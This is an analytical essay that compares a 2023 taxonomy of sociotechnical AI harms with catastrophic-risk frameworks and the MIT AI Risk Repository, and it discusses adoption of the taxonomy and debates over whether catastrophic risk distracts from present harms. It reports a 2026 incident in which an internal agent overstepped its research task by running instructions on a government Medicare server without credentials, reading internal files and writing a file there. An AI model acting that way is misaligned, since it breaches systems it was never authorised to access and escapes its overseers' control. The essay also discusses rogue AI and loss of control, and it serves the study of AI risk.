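Between February and April 2024, the working group tested its definitions by making more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. It measured agreement between annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, and revised definitions where they diverged. This checks consistency more directly than the thematic analysis behind the 2023 taxonomy was meant to. But the annotators belonged to the group writing the definitions, and the group acknowledges that nobody outside it had yet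 tried them. Annotators also mark each harm as actual or potential, a useful distinction that the 2023 taxonomy's five categories don't make.

Incident repositories depend heavily on media, legal and research reports, so they can miss harms that rarely make the news, such as having to repeat oneself to a phone. Vei, who helped write the AIAAIC taxonomy, also wrote ECHO with two co-authors, and they chose Shelby et al.'s 2023 taxonomy for its broad coverage across contexts.

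### Citation, use and adoption

Abercrombie and colleagues cite the taxonomy, while the other teams that worked with its categories used them to label material or write questions. These uses fall short of adoption, in which a company, regulator or standards body would follow the categories in its own assessments. Tantalaki and colleagues suggest that ECHO's grids could feed into the risk and impact assessments required by the European Union's AI Act, and Rismani and colleagues hope that linking measures to hazards and harms will strengthen oversight. These are researchers' proposals to regulators, not regulators' decisions. Eight of the taxonomy's eleven authors worked at Google, but that does not make it Google's assessment procedure.

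Shared vocabulary is also poor evidence that the taxonomy has been adopted. Shelby and colleagues say that earlier research on allocative, representational and quality-of-service harms had already shaped the development of standards. The phrase "allocative harm" in a corporate document may come from the 2017 paper by Barocas and colleagues. Use of the interpersonal and social-system headings, or of all twenty sub-types, would be better evidence that someone had adopted this taxonomy.

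### Whether it improves an assessment

The argument for using the taxonomy is that people who work through a list are less likely to overlook a harm. This is plausible, particularly for beginners, but the studies by Rismani, Tantalaki, Wang and their colleagues don't test it. A direct test would give two teams the same product and only one of them the taxonomy, then compare the harms they found. ECHO had no group working without the taxonomy. It also limited each reader to two harms per question, so a student who saw more could not report them all.

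Shelby and colleagues warn that any classification draws attention to some issues over others. ECHO and the disability review suggest that how much this matters depends on how people use the list. ECHO's readers chose from ready-made options, so they couldn't have identified the forced adoption of assistive technology as a harm. Wang and colleagues used the same categories but started with what disabled people and researchers had described, and were willing to add a heading when something didn't fit. An assessment team can do the same with little extra effort by talking to the people affected before consulting the list.

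A team that has used the taxonomy to list harms still has to decide which to address first. The sub-type "diminished health and well-being" covers both a damaged reputation and a serious injury without ranking them. This is another reason not to use the taxonomy alone to quantify harm, which Shelby and colleagues warn against. ECHO leaves severity and likelihood to later discussion among experts and stakeholders, who would also have to choose the safeguards. Existing measures offer limited help because few come with a criterion. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that people using their own scheme may also put great effort into classifying harms without reducing any.

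Johnson (2023) makes a more basic objection in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, which is about harm minimisation in general, not this taxonomy. He compares harm minimisation to whac-a-mole because a harm goes away for a while and then returns. One of his examples is software that monitored students during remote exams and made more errors with dark-skinned students. A developer could blame the training data, but better face detection would not change the assumption built into the software that every student had a quiet room, keep teachers from taking its flags at face value, or end the university's long reliance on large classes and as little labour as possible.

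Shelby and colleagues would agree with much of this. They write that technical fixes alone can't remedy sociotechnical harms, which require social and cultural change, and their social-system category lets assessors record the wider problem. But ECHO dropped this category, and Rismani and colleagues found no measures for the category's political, cultural or socio-economic sub-types. These tools help assessors most with faults in data and models, which Johnson regards as only part of the problem.

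## How the taxonomy relates to catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or lasting loss of human control over AI. Some developers set a numerical threshold for it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), the company's policy on dangerous model capabilities, covers harms such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The harm from a garbled interview transcript falls far below that threshold.

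Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, wrote an early and widely cited classification with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They described four sources of catastrophe:

- Malicious use: people deliberately use AI to do mass harm, for instance to design a pathogen.
- AI race: competition pushes companies or states to release unsafe systems, or to hand over decisions to them.
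- Organisational risks: a developer with weak safety practices causes a serious accident.
- Rogue AIs: systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people can't bring them back under control.

### Different questions, different lists

Shelby and colleagues collected harms that researchers had already described, often in the words of the people who suffered them. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about events that hadn't happened, so they drew on precedents from outside AI, such as the nerve gas attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the Chernobyl accident. Both papers are meant to help people anticipate harm, but a team using the taxonomy is mostly asking whether a known kind of harm will happen again, which is little help in anticipating a kind that has never occurred.

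The two lists also differ in which harms count and whether it matters who suffers them. Much of the taxonomy is about who gets hurt, and some of its definitions apply only when a system disadvantages a particular social group. A threshold of thousands of deaths does not depend on who dies. An engineered pandemic would pass it, but a biased benefits system could impoverish tens of thousands of families without reaching it.

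The taxonomy sorts harms mainly by effect, so a death falls in the same category whether a terrorist, a careless company or an uncontrolled system caused it. Hendrycks and colleagues sort by cause, because each cause calls for a different defence. Restricting access to a model might stop the terrorist, for example, but it wouldn't help if the developer couldn't control the model. An AI race becomes a harm only through its results, so it has no natural place in a list of harms.

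Severity is the last difference. It decides what gets into a catastrophic-risk scheme in the first place, whereas the taxonomy leaves it out.

### Placing catastrophes in the taxonomy

Most catastrophes do fit somewhere in the 2023 taxonomy, if the assessor doesn't mind losing a good deal of information.

| Event | Likely source, in Hendrycks and colleagues' terms | Nearest sub-type | What the entry would miss |
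| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pandemic | Malicious use | Diminished health and well-being | The number of deaths, and that somebody intended them |
| War that escalates through autonomous weapons | AI race | Political and civic harms | The competition that led to it |
| A dictatorship that AI surveillance makes permanent | Malicious use | Political and civic harms | Whether anyone could ever reverse it |
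| Collapse of financial markets | Organisational risks | Macro socio-economic harms | The difference between a bad afternoon and a depression |
| An AI system that nobody can correct or shut down | Rogue AIs | None | Nearly everything |

These placements follow the paper's own examples. Shelby and colleagues mention collisions as a cause of physical harm and list flash crashes (sudden market falls that automated trading can set off) among the macro socio-economic harms. Under political and civic harms, they say algorithmic systems may destabilise governance or "be used as weapons of war". That phrase is one item in a list, and the same sub-type includes errors in court transcripts.

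The taxonomy has no separate category for rogue AI. Its heading "Loss of agency or control" refers to a person's control over their own life. One of the paper's examples is a photo app that showed someone a picture of their dead mother during working hours. If AI systems took the important decisions out of human hands, everyone affected would lose agency in this sense too, so an assessor could list the event there, but only after it was too late to be useful. The gap exists partly because the taxonomy lists harms, and a system that its developers can't correct but that hasn't yet hurt anyone is a hazard.

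The search terms made the omission of work on loss of control more likely, because all eight of the initial terms contain the word "harm" and much of that work uses other words. Relevant publications already existed, including Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI and a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The overview by Hendrycks and colleagues came out after Shelby and colleagues had finished charting their sources in July 2022.

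But the search terms can't be the whole explanation, because the authors also followed up citations and found some of this literature. They cite *Bridging Near- and Long-term Concerns about AI* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which is about the divide at issue here, but they cite it for financial harm and technological unemployment. A reader looking for types of harm in such a paper will note the unemployment and may reasonably leave out the long-term concerns.

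### Both kinds of concern in one scheme

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched more broadly. They combined "risk", "harm" or "hazard" with terms for AI and for classification, and added documents that experts recommended. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them into seven domains with 24 subdomains, which range from unfair discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20.

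They began with the 2022 classification of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which covers similar concerns to Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, and tried to fit everything else into it. The risks that most often did not fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak governance. The exercise is a useful check on the taxonomy because it shows that a second list of social harms, drawn up by another team using another method, left out much the same risks.

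Slattery and colleagues also published a grid showing which subdomains each framework covers. By their coding, the 2023 taxonomy covers ten, more than the average, and the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues covers six. Only two subdomains appear in both.

| Covered by | Subdomains |
| --- | --- |
| Both | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (4.1); concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits (6.1) |
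| Shelby and colleagues only | Unfair discrimination (1.1); unequal performance across groups (1.3); loss of privacy (2.1); false information (3.1); fraud and targeted manipulation (4.3); overreliance (5.1); loss of human agency (5.2); environmental harm (6.6) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues only | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2); competitive dynamics (6.4); governance failure (6.5); AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) |
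| Neither | Toxic content (1.2); attacks on AI systems (2.2); loss of a shared reality (3.2); inequality and worse jobs (6.2); devaluation of human effort (6.3); dangerous capabilities (7.2); lack of robustness (7.3); lack of transparency (7.4); AI welfare (7.5); multi-agent risks (7.6) |

A blank cell doesn't always mean that a paper omits the risk, because one reviewer coded each risk and put it only in the subdomain that fitted best. Shelby and colleagues write about weapons of war, lost jobs and artists whose ideas a language model exploits, but subdomains 4.2, 6.2 and 6.3 are all blank for them. Their cell for toxic content is also blank, even though the repository's description of that subdomain cites their paper. Hendrycks and colleagues have a blank for dangerous capabilities, even though they are very concerned about AI-designed pathogens.

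The blanks at 7.1 and 7.2 are more informative in the taxonomy's case. None of its categories covers a system pursuing its own goals (7.1). It also excludes dangerous capabilities (7.2), such as skill at hacking or deception, because it defines harm as lived experience and a model can have these capabilities before anyone has used them.

Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appear in 60%, so at least 23% must cover both. Unequal performance across groups, the nearest match to quality-of-service harm, appears in only 16%. The 2023 taxonomy therefore covers a subject that most of the others omit, including most of those that address catastrophe.

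The repository doesn't help anyone choose between the two concerns, though. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are. A team that used all 24 subdomains as a checklist would overlook fewer risks, but would still have to decide whether to prioritize a small chance of disaster over certain daily unfairness.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in June 2026 shows what each approach identifies. The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and has a website for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents the government tabled in parliament.

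An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. According to OpenAI's later email to Services Australia, the model found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or other personal information.

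There is some doubt about whether this was hacking. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived versions of the site directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may only have followed the site's directions. When he wrote in September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. The email, which became public later, makes the innocent explanation harder to defend, because an open address might explain how the agent got in but would hardly explain why it wrote a file to a government server.

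Privacy violations, the taxonomy's most obvious heading for this case, fits badly because, as far as anyone knows, the agent saw no personal information. Political and civic harms include damage to how a nation's services function, which might just cover the days that Services Australia's staff spent investigating. The taxonomy's general definition of harm also requires a system to be deployed, but Mitchell (2026) reports in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that the agent was on a test run.

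The taxonomy has no category for the important fact here, that the agent exceeded its task. The MIT repository has two that plausibly fit, AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) and dangerous capabilities (7.2). Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a very small case of a rogue AI. They might add an organisational failure, since OpenAI's security team documented the breach almost eight weeks afterwards and took another month to tell the Australians. Even so, the frameworks in the repository give this sort of event little coverage. Slattery and colleagues coded risks by who or what causes them, whether they are caused on purpose, and when. No combination in which an AI system causes the risk before deployment makes up more than 2% of the total.

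The Australian government has reacted mainly to what might have happened. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" and said its direct implications were minor but might be more serious in other areas. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's later plans for an AI safety regulator, independent checks of models, and penalties for companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly. A new regulator would be hard to justify by the harm this agent did, but it makes much more sense as a response to a hazard.

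### Does one concern crowd out the other?

Some researchers think that attention to catastrophic risk comes at the expense of people AI is already harming. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, replied that the letter focused on imagined dangers and ignored actual ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Their best argument is that talk of powerful digital minds makes the technology seem responsible for harm, when companies are choosing which products to release and regulators could hold them to account now.

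Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

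This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which the public forgets about discrimination after reading about extinction. It provides little evidence about the version that matters most to critics, which concerns competition for money and legislative time. Survey respondents can worry about both problems at once, but a funder can't spend the same million dollars on both, and a legislature has limited time. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study grants, legislation or company priorities, and a few headlines can't reproduce years of news coverage. Settling the matter would require following budgets and political agendas over time and working out what they would have contained otherwise.

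Other researchers doubt that the two concerns compete. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who helped to write the Weidinger classification, distinguishes two routes to disaster. The decisive route is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative route, manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken a society until a shock that it would once have survived brings it down. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy already includes several of these problems. On this view, a team that reduces disinformation also helps to prevent catastrophe.

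It is hard to show that the harms add up to a catastrophe, because societies also adapt and repair themselves, and a list of harms doesn't show which ones make others worse. Shelby et al. give no method for tracing such links, and Slattery and colleagues say that their repository doesn't capture interactions either. Some catastrophes also don't depend on accumulated harms. For example, an engineered pathogen could kill millions of people even in a society with fair hiring and honest news.

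Alan Chan and colleagues connect the two concerns through a shared cause in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They name four characteristics that make a system more of an agent: its designers don't specify how it should reach its goal, it affects the world without a person in between, it acts as if to achieve a goal, and it plans over long periods. Systems with more of these characteristics can do widespread, delayed damage, often to marginalised people, and are less fully under human control. The Medicare agent had at least the first three. It was given a research task, apparently found its own way of doing it, and acted directly on a government server. A system with the same traits that investigated benefit claims could hurt many poor families. This seems the stronger of the two arguments for a connection, because a developer can examine these traits before release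 without having to predict a society's decline.

Connected problems may still need different tools. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, proposed tests for the largest dangers. Some would check whether a model can do things like hack or help make weapons, and others whether it is inclined to use such abilities against people's wishes. This work needs security experts and biologists, and it has to come before any harm, whereas the best way to learn how a speech recogniser treats its users is to ask them. Slattery and colleagues' grid lists the paper under only two subdomains, 4.2 and 7.2, and lists Shelby et al.'s taxonomy under neither.

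The practical case for separate tools is strong, but it depends on someone addressing the harms that neither tool covers. Slattery and colleagues cite the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of plans that address relatively few risks. The Medicare breach could easily be one of the harms left out, since it caused no known injuries, let alone thousands of deaths.

In their paper, Shelby and colleagues take no side in this dispute. But they ask practitioners to keep imagining harms the taxonomy doesn't list, and that advice applies equally to a list of catastrophes.
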